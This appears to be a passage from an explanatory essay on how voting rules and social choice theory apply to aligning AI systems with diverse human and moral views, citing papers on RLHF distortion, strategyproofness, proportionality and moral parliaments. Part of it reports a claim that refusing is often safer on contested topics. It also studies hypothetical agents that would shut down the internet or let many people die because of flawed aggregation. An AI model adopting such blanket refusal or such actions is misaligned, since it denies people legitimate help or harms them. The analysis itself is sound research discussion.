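The guarantee for maximal lotteries has a short proof. Let U(x) and U(y) be the average values of x and y. The curve that turns gaps into choices is steepest at zero, where its slope is η/4. Its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is s, where s is the chance of choosing an answer worth a full point more, minus one half. It follows that

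support for x over y − ½ ≤ (η/4) × U(x) − s × U(y)

Let x be a draw from the maximal lottery and y the answer with the highest average value. No answer beats a maximal lottery on average, so the left side is at least zero. The best answer can therefore be at most D(η) = (η/4)/s times as valuable as the lottery. If η is 5, this bound is 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53.

The Borda rule requires applying the inequality twice, because the Borda winner need not beat the best answer in a direct comparison. The two are linked only through their results against the sampled answers, and each step can lose a factor of D(η).

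These results are much more favourable than the classical ones, which assume that people always choose the answer they prefer. Gölz and colleagues report that under this assumption the Borda rule and all Condorcet extensions have infinite distortion, as the example with four answers suggests. Among rules that don't use chance, majority voting has the lowest worst-case distortion, which grows with the square of the number of options. They consider this an unnatural recommendation, since few voting theorists favour the rule. It does better on this measure only because a first place guarantees some welfare, while a second place may be worth nothing.

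### Does reward learning break down in practice?

Developers usually penalise drift from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues found that reward learning can do far worse under this penalty. In their example, C is an excellent answer that appears in most comparisons, but the starting model almost never gives it. The penalty keeps C rare, so training can only shift the model between A and B.

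Suppose η is 5 and C appears about 150 times as often in the comparisons as A or B. For 97% of people, C is worth 1, A 0.2 and B nothing. For the other 3%, B is worth 1 and A and C nothing. A and B both lose most comparisons with C, but B loses slightly less often because the 3% nearly always choose it over C. The reward model gives B the higher score, although A is more than six times as valuable on average. If η is 10, a similar example makes A more than 300 times as valuable. In general, the loss can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning's guarantee of D(η) still holds relative to the best model that stays equally close to the starting point.

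The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this mismatch, not disagreement between people, causes the exponential loss. They find that reward learning with capped scores has a distortion of order η × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, in a representative range of penalty strengths. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model, so a hundredfold mismatch contributes a factor of only about 4.6. With no mismatch, reward learning has a distortion of order η, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

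This makes the case against reward learning much weaker for developers who collect comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train. If they reuse comparisons of another model's answers, the mismatch may be larger. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the resulting loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A constant factor can still matter, since a factor of two is enough to reduce the welfare achieved from half of what is possible to a quarter.

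Worst-case bounds also don't show which rule does better on ordinary disagreements. In the earlier example with colours, the Borda rule selects red and the maximal lottery selects blue. If a first choice is worth 1 to everyone, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, red has an average value of 0.7 and blue 0.6. Whenever everyone's strengths of preference are equally spaced like this, the Borda winner maximises average welfare, even though the Borda rule has the weaker worst-case guarantee.

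The loss is also small when people largely agree. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a bound that depends on the gap in average value between giving everyone the best single answer and giving each person their favourite. Suppose η is 5, the best single answer has an average value of 0.80, and giving each person their favourite would raise this to 0.82. With enough data, a maximal lottery then achieves an average value of at least 0.77, whereas the general guarantee is only 0.32.

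They also tested several methods on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained each method on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare using other people's ratings. For each group, they divided the most welfare that any fixed lottery could have given it by the average welfare it received. For the group with the worst result, this ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, a loss of just over a fifth. A method that can give different lotteries to different groups reduced the ratio to 1.08. The test covered only four coffees, but these losses are much smaller than the several-fold losses in the constructed cases.

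These results all assume that one person's welfare is comparable with another's and that η is the same for everyone. If some people are more decisive than others, their more consistent choices will look like stronger preferences in the model. Average welfare is also only one possible goal. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for instance, treats utilitarian alignment and alignment that limits harm as separate optimisation problems. Distortion can be low even when a small group suffers large losses.

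### Asking people for more

Developers could recover some of the missing information by asking different questions. If one person compared the same answers many times and chose independently each time, how often they picked each answer would show how much more they valued one than another. This is unrealistic because people remember their earlier choices, but even two different comparisons per person can help.

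Suppose the 20% who strongly prefer A and the 80% who slightly prefer other answers each compare A with B and then A with C, where B and C have the same value to everyone. Each comparison still splits evenly. But almost everyone in the minority chooses A both times, so about 31% of all people do. If everyone were indifferent, only 25% would. The extra 6 percentage points show that some people strongly prefer A.

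Gölz and colleagues prove that even with two or more comparisons per person, D(η) remains the limit for any rule that gives a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other by majority, a probability of at most one divided by the number of answers. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. To get more welfare in the worst case, a developer must sometimes give a Condorcet loser more probability than that, because it matters a great deal to a minority. Many people would reject that as undemocratic, so better data would not remove the conflict between following majorities and maximising welfare.

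The extra comparison also helps with goals other than average welfare. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences in models where the value each person places on an answer is a weighted sum of its features. A developer could then optimise for any chosen measure of welfare.

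Asking people to pick the best of three answers also provides nearly complete information in a suitable model, according to Halpern and colleagues. Response times can indicate strength of preference without any extra questions, but they need interpretation, since a slow answer could reflect a weak preference or just a long text. Linking comparisons by the same person is simpler. Annotators often label many pairs, so a developer may only need to record who gave each label.

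## Does it matter whether the voters are theories or people?

A voting rule produces the same result whether its weights are a designer's credences in theories or the shares of people who hold each view. But a credence measures how well evidence and arguments support a theory, so a good enough counterargument should reduce it to almost nothing. People keep their full vote even if they argue badly, because a vote is a claim to equal treatment.

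Ignoring people's views can also wrong them, whereas a theory has no interests and so can't be treated unfairly. The claim that equally credible theories deserve an equal say therefore can't rest on fairness. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objects to an early version of this claim because it treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. Many people accept equal votes for citizens whose stakes differ, but equal votes for theories need another justification.

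Sometimes people's votes are evidence too. Suppose 101 people judge whether a statement is true, and each of them is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If people instead divide 60 to 40 over how blunt an assistant should be with a grieving pet owner, the 40% may not be mistaken about anything. But standard reward learning treats both kinds of disagreement as noise.

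### Who can misreport?

People, unlike theories, can lie about their rankings. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result she prefers by reporting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if a rule always selects a single winner and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

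If we read its percentages as 100 people, the earlier example with three winners shows how this affects each rule.

| Rule | Winner if all are honest | Who misreports | False ranking | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | A | The 11 who rank C, B, A | B, C, A | B |
| Pairwise comparison (Simpson–Kramer) | B | The 11 who rank C, B, A | C, A, B | C |
| Borda rule | C | Between 5 and 12 of the 40 who rank B, C, A | B, A, C | B |

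Under majority voting, the 11 abandon their favourite to stop their last choice. Under the Simpson–Kramer method, they move B below A, which creates a cycle in which C has the smallest worst defeat. Under the Borda rule, some of B's supporters pretend that C, their second choice, is the worst option. If all 40 of them do this, A wins, which is the result they like least. (The theorem concerns a single voter, who can change the result in the same ways when the totals are close.)

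With two options, however, majority rule is strategyproof, because a vote for the less-preferred option can only help that option. Pairwise comparison is strategyproof if the rule accepts only rankings that guarantee a Condorcet winner, such as single-peaked rankings along a fixed line. A voter who prefers Y to the winner X already votes for Y over X, so lying cannot help Y beat X. The theorem also does not rule out My Favourite Theory, which is a dictatorship.

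None of this matters for the theories themselves, but somebody has to write down their rankings. A designer who wants a particular result could misstate what a theory implies, or add options that help that result under the Borda rule.

Annotators have more direct opportunities to manipulate the vote. An and Du note that annotators who understand that reward learning follows the Borda rule can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. They conclude that collecting feedback is a mechanism design problem, in which the developer has to choose incentives, sampling methods and a voting rule that still work when people try to manipulate the outcome.

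Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing methods for learning from people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. Under one of them, a single labeller who exaggerates a preference for a feature nobody cares about can, in the worst case, reduce average welfare to almost nothing, even when a nearly ideal result is available. For example, if the answers he wants happen to contain bulleted lists, he can choose lists so consistently that the method infers an intense preference for them.

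Preventing all manipulation can also greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed answers. Suppose there are ten labellers, and the method follows one who values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method selects A, whose average value is 0.1, although B's average is almost 1. A method that chooses between two fixed answers can do just as badly, because both answers may be worthless.

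Their alternative is to estimate how much each labeller values each feature and use the median estimate. Someone who already values detail more than the median labeller cannot move the median by claiming to value it ten times as much. The method also evaluates each way of answering by the least favourable estimate that fits the data. A labeller may still gain by lying, but the gain shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels per person, provided each person's labels cover the possible answers well.

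This result requires that the system can adjust each feature independently, within fixed limits. That is doubtful for language models, because their more detailed answers also tend to be longer. The method may also need a lot of data, because one term in its error bound grows with the number of labellers. If that number doubles, each labeller must provide four times as many labels to keep the term constant.

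These results show that annotators could manipulate the outcome strategically, but they do not measure how often this happens. A paid annotator may not know how the developer combines the labels or care about the outcome. An organised group of users rating answers on a political topic is a more plausible threat.

### Sixty against forty, a hundred times

Some people can have no influence even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose the same 60% of people disagree with the other 40% on a hundred questions, each with two possible answers. Majority voting, pairwise comparison and the Borda rule give the same result when there are only two options, so the 60% win every time. Maximal lotteries also choose the majority's answer every time, because it is the Condorcet winner. A majority of 51% would win all hundred decisions too.

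We can compare this with letting the larger group decide 60 questions and the smaller group 40.

| | Majority decides everything | Decisions split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the 60% agree with | 100 | 60 |
| Decisions the 40% agree with | 0 | 40 |
| Weighted average | 60 | 52 |

If the voters are theories and one of them is true, the weighted average is the expected number of right decisions. Splitting the decisions reduces that number by eight. Splitting also guarantees at least 40 right decisions, which may appeal to someone cautious, but it isn't fairer to anyone. If the voters are people, splitting reduces average satisfaction by the same amount. But the zero in the table now means that 40% of the population never get their way, and avoiding that may well be worth the loss.

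### Giving minorities a share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes two axioms that majority voting, pairwise comparison and the Borda rule all fail in this example. Population-proportional alignment requires each answer's probability to be at least some positive fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. If α is 1, the probabilities match the shares exactly. Population-bounded manipulability limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences. The limit rises with the group's size and reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population.

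Drawing a person at random and giving her favourite answer would satisfy both axioms perfectly. But pairwise comparisons do not show how many people favour each answer. If half the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, then B is nobody's favourite. If all six possible rankings are equally common, B is the favourite of a third of the people. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, so the data are identical.

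The paper's method instead uses an upper bound on each answer's first-place share. People who rank A first support it against every rival, so their share cannot exceed A's lowest support in any pairwise contest. Each answer gets a probability proportional to its bound. With two answers, the probabilities exactly match the first-place shares. In the example with three winners, the bounds for A, B and C are 41%, 51% and 48%, which add up to 140%. Dividing by that total gives A a probability of 29%, B 36% and C 34%. A therefore gets about 0.71 of its 41% first-place share, while C gets more than its 19% because it has broad support.

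Paraphrases cause trouble here too. If we add a second phrasing of B and people are evenly split over which phrasing is better, each phrasing has a bound of 50%, and B's total probability rises from 36% to 53%. The guarantee also weakens as the number of answers, M, grows, because no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. With 100 answers, that limit is 2%.

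Proportionality conflicts with selecting the Condorcet winner, because any other answer that voters favour would get no probability. The paper includes a setting that shifts probability towards answers with higher bounds. At its extreme, this setting turns the method into the Simpson–Kramer method.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the new method without this shift recommended films that beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward learning and 77% for Nash learning. But it gave each film at least 0.49 of its proportional share on average across the trials, while the other two methods left some groups with nothing. A group that misreported its ranking could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward learning, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the new method at a moderate setting.

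The trade-off was smaller in a test on a language model, with groups that preferred different styles of answer. The proportional method raised α to 0.50, from 0.38 with a standard training method, while the win rate against the original model fell only from 84.8% to 84.0%. However, another language model supplied the preferences, so this is weak evidence about people.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train several reward models in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. A set of models is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. If people split 60 to 40, three of five equally weighted models should prefer the majority's answer. The number of models needed depends on how much error is acceptable, not on the number of people.

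Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore add models one at a time, training each on the errors left by the previous ones. They tested this on four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human annotators. On new prompts, two to four models matched the observed vote shares better than any single fixed ranking, and the gains levelled off at around six. A single ranking is an easy benchmark to beat, since on a question with a 60–40 split it predicts 100% for the majority's answer. A Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, but a language model trained to maximise the Bradley–Terry scores would still favour the majority's answer.

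The developer can train a separate version of the language model with each reward model, then show users several answers, combine them into one, let users choose a version, or pick a version at random. If users choose, a minority can get the answers it wants without imposing them on anyone else. This works well for matters of style and much less well when an answer affects third parties.

### Letting theories bargain

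Proportional methods divide influence without accounting for which decisions matter most to each side. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament, which does account for this. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

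The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to bargain. Suppose two theories, one with 60% of the credence and the other with 40%, disagree on a hundred questions. On its own scale, the 60% theory assigns a value of 10 to winning each of the first 90 questions and 1 to winning each of the last ten. The 40% theory, on its own scale, assigns 1 to each of the first 90 and 10 to each of the last ten.

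| Arrangement | Value to the 60% theory | Value to the 40% theory |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decides everything | 910 | 0 |
| Lottery on each question, no bargaining | 546 | 76 |
| The 60% theory gets the first 90, the 40% theory the last ten | 900 | 100 |

The larger theory's delegates have no reason to give up ten decisions under majority rule, but under the lottery both theories gain from the trade, and we can see this without comparing their scales. Delegates also cannot gain influence for their theory by declaring every decision extremely important, because each theory has a fixed number of delegates.

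Newberry and Ord apply this to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that includes vertebrates, 10% in one that includes all animals and 20% in a ban on eating pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which is 50% likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry because no delegates strongly object to it, even though it is only 30% likely to be permissible. This is a reasonable guess, but the example gives too little information about the stakes to derive it.

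A lottery can still select an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. They point out that real politicians would eventually notice the deception, whereas we can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not. We can also stipulate that the delegates do not vote strategically, but we cannot stipulate either of these things about people.

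If the parliament considers each choice separately, it may miss trades across choices and follow a sequence that every theory ranks below another available sequence. Considering all of a person's choices together avoids this but makes the parliament impossible to use. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide when to convene it, which may be enough for one person but is hard to program. They also acknowledge that fully specifying its procedures may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

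Annotators who label separate pairs of answers cannot trade votes. A developer could give each person a fixed budget of points to spend on the questions that matter most to them. Exaggerating how much one question matters would leave fewer points for the others, though people could still spend fewer points on questions they expect to win anyway.

### Should every view get a share?

Proportionality is much harder to defend when a minority's preference is harmful. If 5% of people want an assistant to help stalkers find their victims, a proportional system that receives a million such requests would help about 50,000 times. A designer who is weighing theories can give a terrible view almost no credence, but reducing a group of people's weight because their views are bad abandons the equal treatment that motivated proportionality.

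Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove outlying reward models without losing much calibration. They measure how often a model disagrees with a randomly chosen person and compare this with the lowest rate any model could achieve. Suppose 95% of people disagree with the other 5% about everything. The majority's model disagrees with a random person 5% of the time and the minority's 95% of the time, 19 times as often. Removing the minority's model changes the predicted vote shares by only five percentage points. But if the split is 60–40, the majority's model disagrees with a random person 40% of the time and the minority's 60%, so the minority's model is not an outlier.

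This test measures how unusual a model is, not how harmful. A model that agrees with most people about everything except stalking would pass, while one that reflects a small religious community's harmless but unusual tastes might fail. The developer therefore needs a separate rule about which answers are unacceptable. Halpern and colleagues caution that calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

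Drawing lots separately for related decisions can also produce results that nobody wants. Suppose an AI system plans a hospital, and 60% of people want it in the north of a city and 40% in the south. If the system draws lots separately for where to buy land and where to send the builders, there is a 48% chance that the two locations differ. A single draw for the whole project avoids this, but the developer has to know in advance which decisions belong together. Separate draws for unconnected decisions can still treat identical cases differently.

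### Who gets a vote?

Before choosing a rule, a developer must decide whose views count. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing and argues that designers must answer it themselves at the outset. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that, in practice, a small group of evaluators supplies the comparisons and the model has to generalise from them to a much broader population. Even a perfectly proportional method would reproduce any imbalance in that group.

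An AI system affects some beings that cannot vote, such as future generations and animals. Treating theories as voters lets a designer take their interests seriously even if few annotators do. In Kira's parliament, for example, the theory that counts all animals' welfare, including that of clams, has a tenth of the delegates. However, the designer's credences determine how much these interests count under this approach, and people who disagree may ask why those credences should govern a system they also have to live with.

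Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) respond to this kind of complaint in *A Matter of Principle?*. They argue that AI should be aligned with principles that emerge from a fair process, because the people affected by AI systems are owed a justification. Participants in such a process can give reasons and change their minds, so it does more than combine their existing preferences. It also gives a developer grounds for excluding the preference for helping stalkers, which nobody could justify to the victims.

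If a fair process ends in disagreement, the participants still need a way to decide. They could use different rules for different questions, such as majority rule for factual judgements, individual choice for style and firm limits on harm to others. That would be easier to justify than one rule for everything, but they would need a vote or some other form of aggregation to choose the rules and decide which questions each one covers.

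## What happened when the rules were tried on moral choices?

The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed and someone would die whichever way it went. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 of these people to build an early system that settles moral dilemmas by a vote. It works in four steps:

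1. People compare pairs of outcomes, which differ in features such as the number, age and species of the victims.
2. An algorithm learns a model of each person's preferences from the comparisons.
3. The system combines the individual models into one model of the population.
4. When a new dilemma arises, the system uses this model to predict how people would rank the options, and a voting rule selects one.

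Noothigattu and colleagues meant the vote as a last resort, for cases that neither engineering nor the law resolves.

The choice of rule makes almost no difference in this system. The combined model gives every option a typical value and treats the differences between people's rankings as random variation around these values. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under two standard models of this kind, the option with the highest typical value always wins or ties for first place. The proof covers any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Such rules include majority voting, the Borda rule, the Copeland rule and the Simpson–Kramer method.

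The proof relies on a very strong kind of dominance. It requires that, if A has a higher typical value than B, every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Real disagreement may not meet this condition. In the earlier example with three winners, 12% hold the ranking A, B, C and nobody holds B, A, C, which favours A. But 29% hold A, C, B and 40% hold B, C, A, which favours B. If we fit a single set of scores to that example, as a reward model does, C gets the highest score. All three rules then select C from the model's predictions, but only because those predictions don't preserve the pattern of disagreement that made the rules differ.

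*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the analysis to other kinds of dominance, including a simple majority preference. Many well-known rules still select the dominating option, depending on how the system learns people's preferences. The paper also stresses that nobody should be able to gain by lying or voting several times.

### Voting with predicted rankings

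The rule matters more if each person's model casts its own vote. *WeBuildAI* did this for a service that transports donated food and must decide which organisation receives each donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees built models of their own views, which then voted for them under the Borda rule. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness. However, only about two dozen people took part, and we can learn little about the Borda rule from their confidence in their own models, because the rule was applied only after the models were built.

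*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a better reason for using the Borda rule in such a system. A model will sometimes mispredict how a person would vote, so a good rule should usually select the same option from the predicted rankings as from the true ones. The paper proves that the Borda rule is robust in this sense and that rules satisfying pairwise majority consistency are not.

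Suppose 51 people rank four options A, B, C, D and 49 rank them B, C, D, A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 51 to 49. If the models wrongly predict that two of the 51 put B above A, B becomes the Condorcet winner. Under the Borda rule, B wins with both sets of rankings, beating A by 249 points to 153 with the true rankings and by 251 to 151 with the predicted ones.

The Borda rule can still go wrong when the totals are close. If 67 people rank three options A, B, C and 33 rank them B, C, A, then A wins by 134 points to 133. One wrong prediction that swaps A and B for someone in the larger group gives B the win by the same score, although a majority of 66 to 34 still prefers A to B. A rule can also be robust without choosing well, since prediction errors would never affect a rule that always selected the first option on the list.

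If the goal is average welfare, noise in the rankings is a weaker reason to prefer the Borda rule. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) analyses rankings that depend partly on people's welfare and partly on chance. Under both the Borda and Copeland rules, the worst-case welfare loss does not depend on the number of options.

The Habermas Machine (2024), which uses language models to help groups find common ground, also relies on predicted rankings. It predicts how each member would rank several draft statements of the group's position and combines the rankings with a Condorcet-type rule. Kahng and colleagues' result suggests that a few wrong predictions could change which statement wins a close contest. That may do little harm if both statements are acceptable to most members, but it matters more if one leaves out a minority's main concern.

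### Moral principles as voters

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, reused the Moral Machine data with six moral principles as the voters.

| Principle | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Save the most lives, including animals |
| Classical utilitarianism | Save the most human lives |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Save the most years of human life |
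| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrifice its passengers before involving pedestrians |
| Patient-centred deontology | Do the same, but stay on course if that is impossible |
| Contractarian deontology | Save pedestrians who are crossing legally |

Researchers measured how often each person's choices fitted each principle, using the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 of the study's dilemmas. They used these figures as credences, which determined how many of the 100 delegates in an imaginary parliament each principle received. They built one parliament for each respondent and one from the average credences. They then applied majority voting, the Borda rule and My Favourite Theory to the dilemmas and counted how many principles each decision respected or violated.

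The Borda rule appeared to work well on average, but Kuilman and colleagues declined to claim that it was significantly better than the other rules. The number of principles respected or violated varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one out of six. More importantly, they thought the results depended too much on how they had formulated the principles.

Hedonistic utilitarianism's verdict can depend on the assumed life expectancy. The years of life saved were calculated by assuming that children were 10 years old, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone would live to 85. Saving one child therefore preserves 75 years of life, the same as saving three seniors, so hedonistic utilitarianism is indifferent. With a life expectancy of 80, saving the child would preserve 70 years and saving the three seniors 60, so the principle would favour the child.

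The count of respected principles has a similar weakness. Three of the six principles are forms of utilitarianism, which often agree. A decision that respects only these three has a count of three out of six. If the study had included only one form of utilitarianism, the same decision would have had a count of one out of four.

The experiment was also a weak test of what distinguishes the Borda rule, because every dilemma had only two options. Delegates gave each option 1, 0 or −1 points, using 0 when their principle favoured neither option. Kuilman and colleagues expected this to reduce the number of violations. But a majority vote in which those delegates abstained would always produce the same winner. Any advantage of the Borda rule in this study must therefore come from how it treats abstentions, not from its use of complete rankings.

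### Training agents to act under moral uncertainty

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained agents to act on the combined judgement of two theories. The agents move around a small grid where a runaway trolley is heading for X people. An agent can do nothing or reach a switch that diverts the trolley towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts all harm, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes.

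The experiments compared Nash voting with variance voting. Under Nash voting, each theory is a learning agent that can cast a limited number of votes for or against actions, and the action with the largest credence-weighted total wins. Variance voting prevents theories from voting strategically because it uses their actual scores, rescaled to have the same variance.

In a single trolley problem, the stakes did not affect the outcome of Nash voting. The theory with more credence determined the action whether the trolley was heading for two people or ten, because each theory put its whole voting budget on its preferred action. The agents responded somewhat to the stakes when they faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know how many people would be at risk in the second. A theory could then benefit from saving votes for a more important decision.

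Under variance voting, the agents became more willing to divert the trolley as X grew. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations an agent encounters, so the theories' relative scaling stayed the same from one choice to the next. Rescaling separately at every choice would have prevented the agents from responding to X in this way.

The exchange rate then depends on those situations. Suppose the agent has equal credence in both theories and makes a single choice between diverting the trolley and doing nothing. The two options differ by X − 1 under the utilitarian theory and always by 1 under the deontological theory. In the experiments, X ranged from 1 to 10, so the typical utilitarian difference (its root mean square) is about 5.2. After rescaling, the agent diverts the trolley if (X − 1)/5.2 is greater than 1, or when X is above 6.2.

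If X had ranged from 1 to 100, the typical difference would be about 57, and the agent would divert the trolley only to save more than 58 people. It would let 50 people die to spare one, even though its credences and theories had not changed. A developer who used this method would therefore have to justify the mix of training situations on moral grounds, much as MacAskill and colleagues have to justify the sizes of options.

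### Compromises and a doomsday button

A second experiment added a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

If X is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best action under both theories. Nash voting essentially never selected this compromise, because the more credible theory's votes could always secure its preferred action. When the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced, they voted less tactically and sometimes reached the compromise. Variance voting selected it whenever the credences were fairly similar, and more often as X increased.

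Ecoffet and Lehman did not test the Borda rule. They mention MacAskill's proposal to use it for merely ordinal theories, but for simplicity their experiments include only theories with magnitudes. When X is above 2, the two theories rank the three actions in opposite orders, so majority, pairwise and Borda voting would all select the more credible theory's favourite. If the credences are equal, the compromise can at best tie.

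The third experiment exposed a serious fault in variance voting. The agent again chose between one bystander and X people, but it could also trigger a "doomsday" event, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Doomsday was never the preferred option under either theory, yet adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

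The doomsday option greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian scores, so rescaling shrinks the gap between the utilitarian scores of the other two actions. In the simplified single choice with X at 10, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%. Adding the doomsday option raises that threshold to 78%.

Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend that fix to more complicated ones. Nash voting passed the test. The Borda rule would pass it too, because both theories rank doomsday last, so including it raises the other two options' scores equally.

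Ecoffet and Lehman also explain why an agent should not choose a moral theory at random at every step. Suppose it draws each theory with probability equal to its credence, and a theory with 0.1% credence calls for permanently shutting down the internet. After 1,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that the agent has shut it down. Drawing only once, before deployment, would reduce this risk, but many developers might deploy agents with their own draws, and every update of the credences would seem to require a new draw.

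In these experiments, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the scores themselves, tested only two theories at a time and trained each variant once. The failures follow from how the methods work, so they would probably recur elsewhere, but the experiments cannot show how often they would matter in a realistic setting.

### The same beliefs with different methods

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared more methods on the question of how to divide money between charitable projects. In its *Moral Parliament Tool*, users divide the seats of an imaginary parliament between worldviews, each of which combines a moral theory with views about matters such as risk and the importance of future people. The tool calculates how strongly each worldview supports each of 19 hypothetical projects, then combines these judgements by a method the user chooses.

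One test used a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Various utilitarian views together held about two thirds of the seats in the parliament. It considered nine projects, three each on global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects on catastrophic risks |
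| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining | A wider spread |

In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, used the tool to test several other sets of credences. He found that, with the same moral beliefs and factual assumptions, the choice of method could send at least 75% of the money to any one of the three causes, and in some cases nearly all of it.

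He then gave equal credence to a set of consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their outcomes, and added a tenth project, on reducing the worst methods of pest control. The allocation under the Borda rule changed substantially, while the other methods' results changed only slightly. The Borda rule's dependence on the list of options thus appeared in a realistic kind of decision, where nobody had designed the extra option to cause trouble. Because he added only one project, this does not show how often such changes occur.

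Some of the disagreement between methods is less troubling than it looks. For example, My Favourite Theory and bargaining reflect different views on whether a donor should diversify. The methods may agree when a parliament must choose a single project to fund. In Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements*, both the Borda rule and ranked-choice voting selected a vaccine outreach project.

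Factual assumptions can matter as much as the method. The Cassandra Fund, a hypothetical project that raises public awareness of threats to humanity's existence, did poorly under every method that Rethink Priorities reported for a parliament representing all the worldviews equally. When they made the project's potential benefits ten times as large, it did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but still not under approval voting. A method that mostly ignores magnitudes keeps exaggerated estimates from changing the decision, but it does the same with accurate ones.

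The numbers behind these results are judgements that Rethink Priorities spent many hours discussing and found hard to agree on. It also acknowledges that its scoring system may not suit deontological theories. Davis concludes that donors should not be confident that any particular intervention is best, and sees the disagreement between methods as some evidence for diversifying. Donors can diversify by splitting a budget, but the car in the Moral Machine cannot, because it has to go one way or the other.

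### Which compromises do people prefer?

If the methods disagree and the arguments for each are inconclusive, one could ask people which results they find reasonable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, did this for two formulas that use magnitudes. The Utilitarian Sum adds up the benefits to each group, weighted by the group's size. The Nash Product multiplies them instead:

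N(A) = u₁(A)^b₁ × u₂(A)^b₂ × …

Here u₁(A) is the benefit of option A to the first group and b₁ is that group's share of the population. Multiplication favours more equal results because a very small benefit to any group lowers the product.

Participants imagined a local health department choosing between three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal reduces the cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the other two. Another reduces it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum of reductions, at 203 to 153, but the second has a product about 13 times as large.

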